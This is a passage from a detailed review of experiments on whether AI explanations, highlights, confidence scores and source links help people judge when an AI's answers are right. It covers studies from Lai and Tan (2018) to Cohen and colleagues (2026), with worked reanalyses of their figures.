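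Once the interviewers had introduced explanations, interviewees' views of them depended on the purpose of the search. Ten of the 12 rated explanations as unhelpful for a question with one clear answer, such as the date of an election. For learning about a broad topic, nine rated them very helpful and three somewhat helpful. Interviewees also wanted more explanation when the stakes were high, as with medical questions. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and people don't always use what they ask for. Still, the interviews suggest that an explanation could be truthful and easy to read but unhelpful for some searches.

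### Highlights on the output of language models

Later tests use much stronger AI systems. Two from 2025 compare highlights with proper black-box versions and report opposite results on speed.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. In each condition, they judged 20 responses with help from GPT-4, which was right on 16 of them. Highlights marked the phrases that GPT-4 considered good praise. The highlights had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, but they slowed people down. Tutors took 11.1 seconds per response with highlights and 5.9 with the verdict alone, and the other participants took 12.6 and 6.9. In every condition, both groups were less accurate than the AI, which scored 80%.

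In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students checked language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, which included step-by-step reasoning. One group saw colours linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question, while the other saw identical text without colours. Half of the answers were wrong, and students had at most two minutes for each.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
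|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Right answers recognized | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers recognized | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights saved a quarter of the time, as COVAR did in 2019, but students missed many more errors. With about thirty students in each group, the drop in accuracy on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller rise on right answers easily could be. A colour link shows that the model used a fact from the question, but the model can copy every number correctly and still subtract where it should have added.

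Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Taking the averages at face value, highlights improve overall accuracy when

5.7 × share of right answers > 17.4 × share of wrong answers

which is true once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, students would judge about 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. They would also let 45% of its errors through instead of 28%. Nguyen and colleagues likewise expect highlights to raise accuracy on realistic mixtures of answers, but that average would be little comfort where a single missed error is costly.

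The length of the material probably explains much of the disagreement about speed. Chen and colleagues' participants could judge a response in about six seconds, so highlights gave them something extra to read. Nguyen and colleagues' students needed a minute to follow an argument and could use the colours to help them. The 2019 gain in speed has therefore held up for some tasks but not others. The gain in accuracy has not held up as evidence of better judgement, because highlights did not clearly help people catch more of the AI's mistakes in any of these experiments.

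People may also dislike highlights for reasons unrelated to their effect on decisions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people two kinds of explanation for an AI's verdicts on whether reviews were fake. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short list of reasons written by a language model. People strongly preferred the written reasons on all six rating scales, including trust and support for decisions. Many found the highlights arbitrary, understandably, since fake and genuine reviews use much the same words.

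These ratings do not show that written reasons lead to better decisions. The answers on several scales were almost perfectly correlated, so they may measure little more than a general liking. The researchers also told the language model to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and did not test whether its reasons matched the classifier's.

Highlights can do more to expose errors if they mark what the AI is unsure of. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes a test with a search tool built on a language model. In one task, the tool gave a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it reported the figure for the wrong seat position. Few people questioned it. When the tool coloured low-confidence facts, more people asked a follow-up question, and accuracy on that task more than doubled. On routine tasks, where the tool was reliable, accuracy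 was high with or without colours. These highlights help people find errors only when the model has low confidence in the facts it gets wrong. An error made with high confidence would stay unmarked, and people might trust it more as a result.

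## Judging reviews and law-school questions with an AI of equal skill

If an AI is much better than people at a task, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to accept more of its answers. To remove that advantage, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well, then tested whether explanations still helped.

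### Gains from accepting a better judge's answers

An earlier experiment by Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, shows how large the advantage can be. Online workers each judged whether 20 hotel reviews came from real guests or had been made up by other workers. Each group had 80 people, who earned 5 cents per review and 2 cents more for each correct answer. The AI was a simple classifier that added up word weights.

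| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (AI alone) | 87.0% |

Highlights seem to have added more than ten points to the verdict alone. But people who saw them accepted 78.7% of the AI's verdicts, and somebody who accepted that share at random, without reading a single review, would have scored

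0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

or 71%, which is barely worse. The two published rates imply that people with highlights accepted about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones.

Highlighting random words also raised acceptance, but only to 73.4%. Telling participants that the AI was 50% accurate, no better than chance, raised acceptance too. This effect largely disappeared when participants were also told that the AI was right 5 times out of 10.

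Lai and Tan concluded that people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, because all five groups that saw verdicts accepted right ones more often. But the difference was significant in only two of those groups, and not in the group with real highlights. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, interpret the same results as a general rise in acceptance, which seems to fit the numbers better.

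Bansal and colleagues looked at earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's results. In all seven for which they could give figures, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. None of these experiments had therefore achieved complementary performance, and removing the people would have improved accuracy further.

### What accepting more answers does to accuracy

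As the first section showed, an equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong answers improves accuracy on yes-or-no questions whenever the AI is right more than half the time:

change = rise × (share of AI answers that are right − share that are wrong)

People who are good at a task already give most of the AI's right answers on their own, so they have little room to accept more of them. An explanation can change their answer only where they would have disagreed with the AI. The results therefore may not show that the problem remains when the AI's skill matches people's.

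Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for this situation. With P for the person's accuracy alone and A for the AI's,

accuracy together = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − bad switches) + (1 − P) × A × good switches

Good switches are the share of cases with a wrong first answer and a right AI answer in which the person changes to the AI's. Bad switches are the same share for cases with a right first answer and a wrong AI answer. If both rise by the same amount, most of the terms cancel and

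change = rise × (A − P)

The formula assumes that the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent, but this last result holds even if they are not. Indiscriminate switching therefore helps when the AI is better than the person, hurts when it is worse and makes no difference when they are equally good.

The table applies both calculations to a ten-point rise. Each entry shows correct answers gained and lost per 100 yes-or-no questions. The last column assumes a person who is right 80% of the time when working alone.

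| AI is right | Acceptance of all AI answers rises by 10 points | Switching after disagreement rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | +6 − 4 = +2 | +1.2 − 3.2 = −2 |
| 80% of the time | +8 − 2 = +6 | +1.6 − 1.6 = 0 |
| 95% of the time | +9.5 − 0.5 = +9 | +1.9 − 0.4 = +1.5 |

With the 60% AI, the two columns have opposite signs. As with user C in the first section, the result depends on which cases are in the denominator. The last column is the better guide when people can do the task themselves. For the hotel reviews, A − P was 36 points, so raising the switching rate by ten points would have added 3.6 points of accuracy even if people were no better at judging when to switch. With an AI of equal skill, more switching alone would add nothing, so any gain from explanations would have to come from people choosing better when to switch.

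### Three tasks and four ways to show an answer

Bansal and colleagues asked people to sort two sets of reviews into positive and negative, and to answer questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They ran pilot tests to measure how accurate people were without AI, then selected questions so that the AI's accuracy would be similar. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones.

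| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| People alone, in the pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Pay per correct answer | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.30 |
| Bonus | $0.50 above 90% correct, $1 above 95% | Same | $1, $2 or $3 for reaching 30%, 50% or 85% |

The bonuses were meant to reward people for doing better than the AI. Nobody could earn a bonus on the reviews by copying the AI's answers, but copying them on the LSAT questions would have earned the $2 bonus, so only the largest bonus there required doing better than the AI.

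The study had 1,626 participants, all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with roughly 95 in each group. One group per task worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, in one of four forms:

- **Confidence only.** The screen showed the answer and how confident the AI was in it, for example 62.7%. The researchers had adjusted the review scores to match how often the AI was right.
- **Top answer explained.** The screen also gave reasons for the AI's answer. For reviews, these were highlighted words, which LIME chose.
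- **Top two answers explained.** People also saw the case for the AI's second choice, in a different colour.
- **Adaptive.** The screen explained only the top answer when the AI was confident and the top two when it was not.

For reviews, the adaptive form used the median confidence, about 89%, as its threshold. A second adaptive group saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand, to test whether better highlights would be more effective.

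No software at the time could write sensible explanations for LSAT questions, so the researchers wrote them. They shortened a textbook's explanations for the correct options and made up equally short arguments for the wrong ones, which they tried to make just as reasonable. None of these explanations reflected how RoBERTa had reached its answers. The LSAT task therefore tested the effect of plausible arguments more than the effect of insight into an AI.

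### Better together, with or without reasons

People with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone in every group and on every task. This result, called complementary performance, did not occur in Lai and Tan's experiment or in Schmidt and Biessmann's.

Explanations did not measurably add to it. Bansal and colleagues give exact accuracy in their text for only a few of the beer groups. The table's other figures come from a re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, who compared every group that used the AI with the same benchmark. The entries are accurate to about one point.

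| | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82% | 88% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% |
| Confidence only | 89% | 90% |
| Top answer explained | 88% | 91% |
| Top two answers explained | 87% | 90% |
| Adaptive, AI's highlights | 88% | 91% |
| Adaptive, hand-picked phrases | 89% | 90% |

On the LSAT questions, the confidence-only group got 20.1% more answers right than people alone, and explanations again made no significant difference.

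People and the AI were only roughly equal in skill, because unaided people did worse on beer reviews and better on book reviews than in the pilots. But the gap was at most four points, compared with 36 in Lai and Tan's study.

For beer reviews, explaining the top answer had no detectable effect on accuracy, and the published averages and spreads make a true gain of more than about one point unlikely. For book reviews, a gain of up to three points would still fit the data.

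However, the study's baseline showed people the AI's answer with a confidence score, and no condition showed the answer alone. The study therefore did not test whether explanations would help people who have no confidence score. Bansal and colleagues chose this stronger baseline because most models can produce a confidence score and earlier research suggested that seeing one helps people make better decisions.

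The AI's confidence score was already very useful without an explanation. For both kinds of review, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was above the median and on 18 of the 25 below it. Someone who followed the AI on the confident half and their own judgement on the rest, with the usual 82% accuracy for beer reviews, would score (96 + 82) ÷ 2 = 89%, which is what the confidence-only group achieved. This reconstruction is rough, because people were probably somewhat less accurate than usual on the reviews where the AI was less confident, but it shows how little an explanation could add to the score.

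### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out in the averages. People shown the explanation had become more willing to accept the AI's answers in general. An earlier pilot with beer reviews and a simpler classifier had shown the same pattern. Bansal and colleagues do not report significance tests for the results split by whether the AI was right, but the direction of the effects fits the averages, because accepting answers indiscriminately changes accuracy very little when the person and the AI are equally skilled.

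Book reviews were an exception, as explaining the top answer improved accuracy by about 5% on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues give two reasons that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, they suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy for people to spot, so people learned to rely on it less. In another, they write that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's errors on books than in the other tasks. It is clearer that the AI could help less with books, because it was right about few of the reviews that people found difficult. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the LSAT task.

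The adaptive explanations were meant to make people more careful with the AI's low-confidence answers. They did lower agreement with those answers, but accuracy did not improve. People who doubt an answer still have to find a better one, and the second explanation may not have helped them do that. The adaptive explanations also could not expose the AI's one high-confidence mistake in each set of reviews, because they gave only supporting reasons for that answer.

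Participants liked the hand-written material more than its effect on accuracy would justify. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. Of the 409 comments that the researchers classified, only 17 mentioned using explanations to check the AI, while 29 mentioned using them to read faster. The study did not compare the groups' speed, so explanations may have helped people work faster without changing their accuracy.

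### Relying too much or choosing the wrong cases

Bansal and colleagues thought explanations had probably failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the LSAT data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that over-reliance was only a small part of the problem.

They imagine an ideal chooser who sees the question, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The chooser cannot give a third answer. This leads to three reference scores:

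- The **rational baseline** is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and always following the person.
- The **rational benchmark** is the ideal chooser's average score when deciding case by case. It is the most that anybody could expect to achieve by combining the two answers.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the ideal chooser's score when required to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.

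Guo and colleagues use "reliance level" for what the first section called the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person's final answer is the AI's. By their definition, a person over-relies on the AI when this share is higher than the ideal chooser's and under-relies when it is lower. This measure doesn't count the wrong answers a person accepts, so someone can have the ideal reliance level and still follow the AI in the wrong cases.

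The shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two losses:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss is the drop from failing to tell good advice from bad.

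In an invented example, a person and an AI each get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. They agree on 60, of which 50 are right, and disagree on 40. In 20 of the disagreements, the signs favour the AI, and it is right in 16. In the other 20, the signs favour the person, who is also right in 16. The ideal chooser follows the signs and gets 50 + 16 + 16 = 82 right. The baseline is 70, so combining the answers can add at most 12.

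The real person follows the AI in 24 disagreements, 14 times when it is right and 10 times when it is wrong, and finishes with 74. An ideal chooser who also had to follow the AI 24 times would take the 20 cases that favour it and 4 of the others, for an average score of 79.6. So

reliance loss = (82 − 79.6) ÷ 12 = 20%

discrimination loss = (79.6 − 74) ÷ 12 = 47%

The person captured the remaining 33% of the possible gain. Persuading this person to trust the AI a little less could recover at most 2.4 points, while following the AI just as often but in better-chosen cases could recover 5.6 points.

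The LSAT results followed the same pattern. People in every group scored above the baseline, consistent with Bansal and colleagues' finding of complementary performance, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI somewhat more often than the ideal chooser, which lowered their scores very little. Discrimination loss was much larger, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

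Two features of the data make the exact sizes uncertain. LSAT participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so the analysis had to take people's independent answers from the unaided group. The main version of the benchmark is also based on the experiment's results for just 20 questions, so its ideal chooser in effect knows which ones the AI got wrong, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis more cautiously by grouping similar questions, and discrimination loss still dominated.

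### What would help people tell the cases apart

Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people tell when the AI is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail. Adjusting people's overall trust would have helped little in the LSAT task. They suggest giving information about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, whereas methods like LIME describe only how the AI reached an answer. They also note that an explanation derived from the question and the AI's answer would give the ideal chooser no new information. It may still help real people, but only by making the available information easier to use.

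The right remedy depends on the task, though. When Guo and colleagues applied their method to Lai and Tan's fake reviews, the AI alone did almost as well as the ideal chooser. Combining its predictions with people's guesses could add almost nothing, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance. Berger and colleagues found that accepting more advice would have helped people considerably with the fake reviews. With the book reviews, people were already close to neutral between accepting and rejecting advice, and they mainly needed to get better at telling when it was right.

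Berger and colleagues' wider results confirm that people find it hard to tell when an AI is right. Across ten data sets on tasks from skin cancer to news headlines, people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they mostly kept their own answer either way. The LSAT task was therefore typical in how poorly people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but unusual in that they relied on the AI slightly too much. Four of the ten sources had also tested explanations, which did not consistently help people make that distinction.

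In their alternative, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who does not see the AI's answer settles any disagreement, so nobody has to judge the AI's advice. In simulations with the recorded answers, this did better than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. For beer reviews, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and 30% of the reviews would have needed a second person.

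A confidence score is a simpler way to show when an AI is likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues tested one with 72 people, who guessed from census records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's information and made a final choice. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, while the AI was right 75% of the time. Without scores, people followed the AI about equally often whether it was sure or unsure. With scores, they followed it much more often when its confidence was above 80% (p < .001 for the change in pattern). Zhang and colleagues call this better-calibrated trust, although they measured trust through reliance.

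However, final accuracy did not improve. People struggled with the same cases as the AI and were less accurate than it at every level of confidence, so their own judgement was a poor substitute when the AI was unsure. Complementary performance requires people to have knowledge that the AI lacks, which was rarely the case in this task.

A second experiment replaced the scores with a bar chart of how much each fact, such as age or marital status, had contributed to the AI's prediction. People who saw the chart followed the AI about equally often however confident it was, as did people who saw only its prediction. They could have added up the bars on each side and taken a near tie as a sign that the AI was unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bars looked sensible, and those bars often did even when the AI was unsure. Only nine people saw the charts,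 so the experiment is weak evidence that such explanations cannot help, but its result agrees with the much larger study by Bansal and colleagues.

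## Answering questions with reasons written by a language model

For the law-school questions in the 2021 experiment, people had to write the AI's reasons because no software could. Language models now do this by default, usually answering a factual question with a short answer and then a paragraph supporting it. But they can write an equally fluent paragraph for a wrong answer, so the paragraph may not help people decide whether to believe the answer.

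### Eight versions of an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer 48 factual and mathematical questions. People accepted 33 of its 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. Follow-up questions barely helped. When participants repeated the tasks with suggested prompts such as "Explain step by step", they gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19. Over both rounds, people avoided a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, 7 of them after checking a source.

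The main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. One question, for example, was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with written reasons, one with three links to sources, and one with both reasons and links. Participants saw Theta's answer from the start and never learned whether it was right. They could open the links but not search elsewhere.

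The researchers used 12 questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. For each question, they asked GPT-4o, ChatGPT's newest model at the time, why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct. The links came from Perplexity, a search engine built on a language model, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

In the table, the last two rows average the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong.

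| | Answer only | Reasons | Links | Reasons and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Final accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Seconds per question | 58 | 64 | 79 | 82 |

The first column shows the black-box version, in which people saw only the answer. They accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions whose true answers sound unlikely. Some of this over-reliance therefore comes from people's own mistaken beliefs, and a one-step design cannot separate these from the AI's influence.

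Reasons raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points (p = .002) and of wrong answers by 4.6 points, though the second rise is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of this size. But Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rises, and conclude that reasons make people rely more on an answer whether it is right or wrong. Links, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = .002).

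No version did much better than the 50% that anyone would score by accepting everything. Theta was also far less reliable than a real assistant would be on most questions, and this affects which version comes out best. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be

0.9 × right answers accepted + 0.1 × wrong answers rejected

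which gives 63% for the answer alone, 69% with links, 72% with reasons and 74% with both. Links alone beat the combination only when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Even the best of these figures is well below the 90% that people would get by accepting every answer, so with a reliable AI under-reliance would do more damage than over-reliance.

### Why links and contradictions work differently from fluent reasons

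Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with reasons but no links scored 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so people evidently could not tell good reasons from bad ones. GPT-4o had written reasons for both right and wrong answers on request. Since it can justify either answer, its reasons give the reader little information about which one is true.

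A web page with population figures shows the same numbers whichever answer Theta gives, so it can contradict a wrong answer. With links but no reasons, the average rating was 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when the linked pages contradicted it.

Participants opened a link for only 26% of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one, so most never found out whether the pages disagreed. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open them and 19.5% for people who had none. People who opened a link still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so these figures have the same weakness as the comparison of people who did and did not watch the news videos.

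Contradictions within an explanation were a different kind of clue that the answer was wrong. They appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers and in none of those it wrote for right answers. In one, GPT-4o answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would mean roughly half live there. In another, it answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

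People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose reasons contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose reasons were consistent (p = .002). Readers can find a contradiction from the text alone, but most either missed it or ignored it. Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that contradictory reasons led to less over-reliance than no reasons. The averages hardly support this, because people accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came without reasons.

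The contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three questions and were not assigned at random, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. An experiment that removed the contradictory sentence from half of the copies would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of contradictions. Stronger models probably contradict themselves less often, so this clue may also become rarer. Their remaining mistakes would then come with reasons that read well.

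### Visual puzzles and logic problems

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (April 2026, revised August 2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues compared written reasons with other kinds of support in three experiments. Their participants were science and engineering students, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

Two of the experiments used visual puzzles from the RAVEN collection. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. The AI's answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model that Anthropic released in 2025, or from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. Claude wrote reasons for its own answers. To explain DCNet's answers, the researchers covered one small square of each picture at a time, measured how much the network's score for its answer changed, and coloured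 the picture to show which areas mattered most.

The first experiment measured the effect of the AI's answer separately from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either written reasons or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation (p = .010).

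In the second experiment, the researchers split 100 other students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI. The others saw the AI's answer alone, with written reasons, with a heatmap, or with the probability that DCNet gave each of the eight options. In the third experiment, they split 80 students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, reasons and probabilities. One group saw its answers with the human-written reasons from the 2021 study. In both experiments, the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten.

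Cohen and colleagues measured what they call error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers for which the person gave the correct answer instead. This is stricter than counting how often people rejected a wrong answer, because with eight options somebody can reject the AI's choice and still pick another wrong one. A recovery rate of 16% therefore does not mean that people accepted the other 84% of the AI's errors.

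| | Right AI answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: no AI | – | – | 24.6% |
| Puzzles: written reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: reasons by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: reasons by people | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

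On the puzzles, people given probabilities recovered from 30 wrong answers, compared with 13 for people given written reasons, but each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers. The test across all four groups with an AI narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they accepted right answers (p = .210) or in accuracy, which ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%. The August revision therefore reports the recovery figures without treating them as an established difference, and concludes that no kind of added support beat the AI's answer alone.

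A larger sample would not settle the question, because the groups saw different mistakes. People with written reasons saw Claude's answers, people with probabilities saw DCNet's, and the researchers picked a separate set of puzzles for each. DCNet's errors may have been easier to correct.

The probabilities contained information that people failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a computer had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than 10 points apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The whole gain would have come from accepting more of DCNet's right answers, since recovery would have fallen slightly, to 31.2%.

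On the logic problems, the group shown ChatGPT-5's reasons was the most accurate by a wide margin (p < .001 against every other group) and the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Compared with the answer alone, the reasons raised acceptance of right answers by 27 points and recovery from wrong ones by 20 points. Most of the experiments described earlier found a gain only when the AI was right, so a gain on both right and wrong answers would be an important exception.

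The evidence for the recovery half is weaker than it looks. The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 22.30, for recovery and accuracy, which are different measures with different averages. In the puzzle experiment, where the groups were the same size as here and each person also saw four wrong answers, the gap between the best and worst recovery rates was similar, but the test result was only 7.59. The 22.30 fits the accuracy results much better and probably belongs to them. If so, the true result for recovery may not be significant.

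The logic experiment also had no group without an AI, so it cannot establish complementary performance. ChatGPT-5's reasons may have done better because they addressed more of the question. The researchers asked it for one or two sentences on each of the four options and showed the output unedited. If participants saw all of it, they had a short explanation of every option, whereas an argument for a single answer leaves the reader to work out what is wrong with the others.

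Probabilities did not help on the logic problems, probably because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The word "probability" also meant different things in the two experiments. DCNet's probabilities came from the scores it used to choose its answer, while ChatGPT-5 wrote its probabilities as part of its reply because the prompt asked for them.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit verbal problems because readers can compare them directly with the text, whereas in visual problems readers have to translate them back into shapes and positions. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered. The quality of the reasons may well have mattered, since Claude had such trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles that the researchers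 added the numbers to its prompt.

### More persuasive reasons

If fluent reasons can lead people to accept wrong answers, more persuasive reasons might do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, published in May 2026. Their 320 participants judged either whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year or whether a student would pass a course. Depending on their group, participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. For the extreme version, the researchers requested "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" in the prompt. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

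All three styles could explain away facts that didn't fit the prediction. GPT-4o predicted a high income for a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation was that executives often get bonuses and stock options, the persuasive one was that the manager's hourly wage might be high, and the extreme one was that the short week was "a strategic choice".

The researchers had predicted that stronger persuasion would increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not change measurably (p = .44), and reliance did not rise steadily with persuasion. Participants followed the AI most often when it gave neutral reasons, significantly more than when it gave only a prediction (p = .03). They followed it less often when the reasons were extreme, possibly because they found those reasons unconvincing.

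In an exploratory analysis, reasons raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. An equal rise in both would still have improved accuracy slightly, because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. But a rise of five percentage points in both would add only about two points of accuracy, too few for this experiment to detect reliably.

Extremely persuasive reasons also slowed people down, and the published times understate how long people took with every style. The text appeared word by word, with an average delay of about a sixteenth of a second per word, and timing started only when the text was complete. For a 150-word explanation, the published times therefore leave out about nine seconds.

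### Reasons for a verdict and reasons for doubt

A model can also explain why it is unsure. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared such explanations with ordinary ones in a fact-checking task. The experiment is also a chapter of Sun's thesis. The 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. The model was wrong on four of the eight. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or "do more research". They could click to open two pieces of evidence on the same page.

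One group saw reasons for the verdict. Another saw reasons for the model's level of certainty. A separate method produced these by finding the passages where the claim and the evidence agreed or conflicted, then having the model describe how those passages affected its certainty. The third group saw only the verdict and the percentage.

One claim was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The AI wrongly judged it true, with 73% certainty. As a reason for the verdict, it cited a passage about the "vast majority of brands", which does not support a claim about all tea bags. Readers shown the reasons for uncertainty could see the refutation next to the verdict, because those reasons quoted the same source's words "not all tea bags" and mentioned a brand that uses paper.

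| | No reasons | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used (over-reliance) | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| People who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Warren and colleagues expected reasons for uncertainty to reduce over-reliance. Over-reliance was lowest in the group that saw these reasons, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .307). That group also followed the fewest correct verdicts, so even if the differences are real, they seem to reflect general caution more than an ability to spot errors. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory or hard to follow.

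Participants consulted the evidence far more than those in Kim and colleagues' study. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The researchers suggest that access to evidence kept the reasons from increasing over-reliance, but the experiment did not test this because every group had the evidence. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of committing to an answer, while people using Theta had to pick one. This difference may explain the lower over-reliance just as well.

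People who were given reasons were much less likely to open all the evidence, though they did not accept measurably more wrong verdicts. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so people who read the evidence had to judge its quality without knowing where it came from. Some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, which is a weak test because an unreliable source can quote numbers too.

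The certainty percentage misled people. To balance the experiment, the researchers had chosen claims so that the AI was right on half of its high-certainty verdicts and half of its low-certainty ones. The percentage therefore did not indicate which verdicts were right, but participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Relying more on the high-certainty verdicts would have made sense if the AI's certainty had matched its accuracy, and participants received no feedback showing that it did not.

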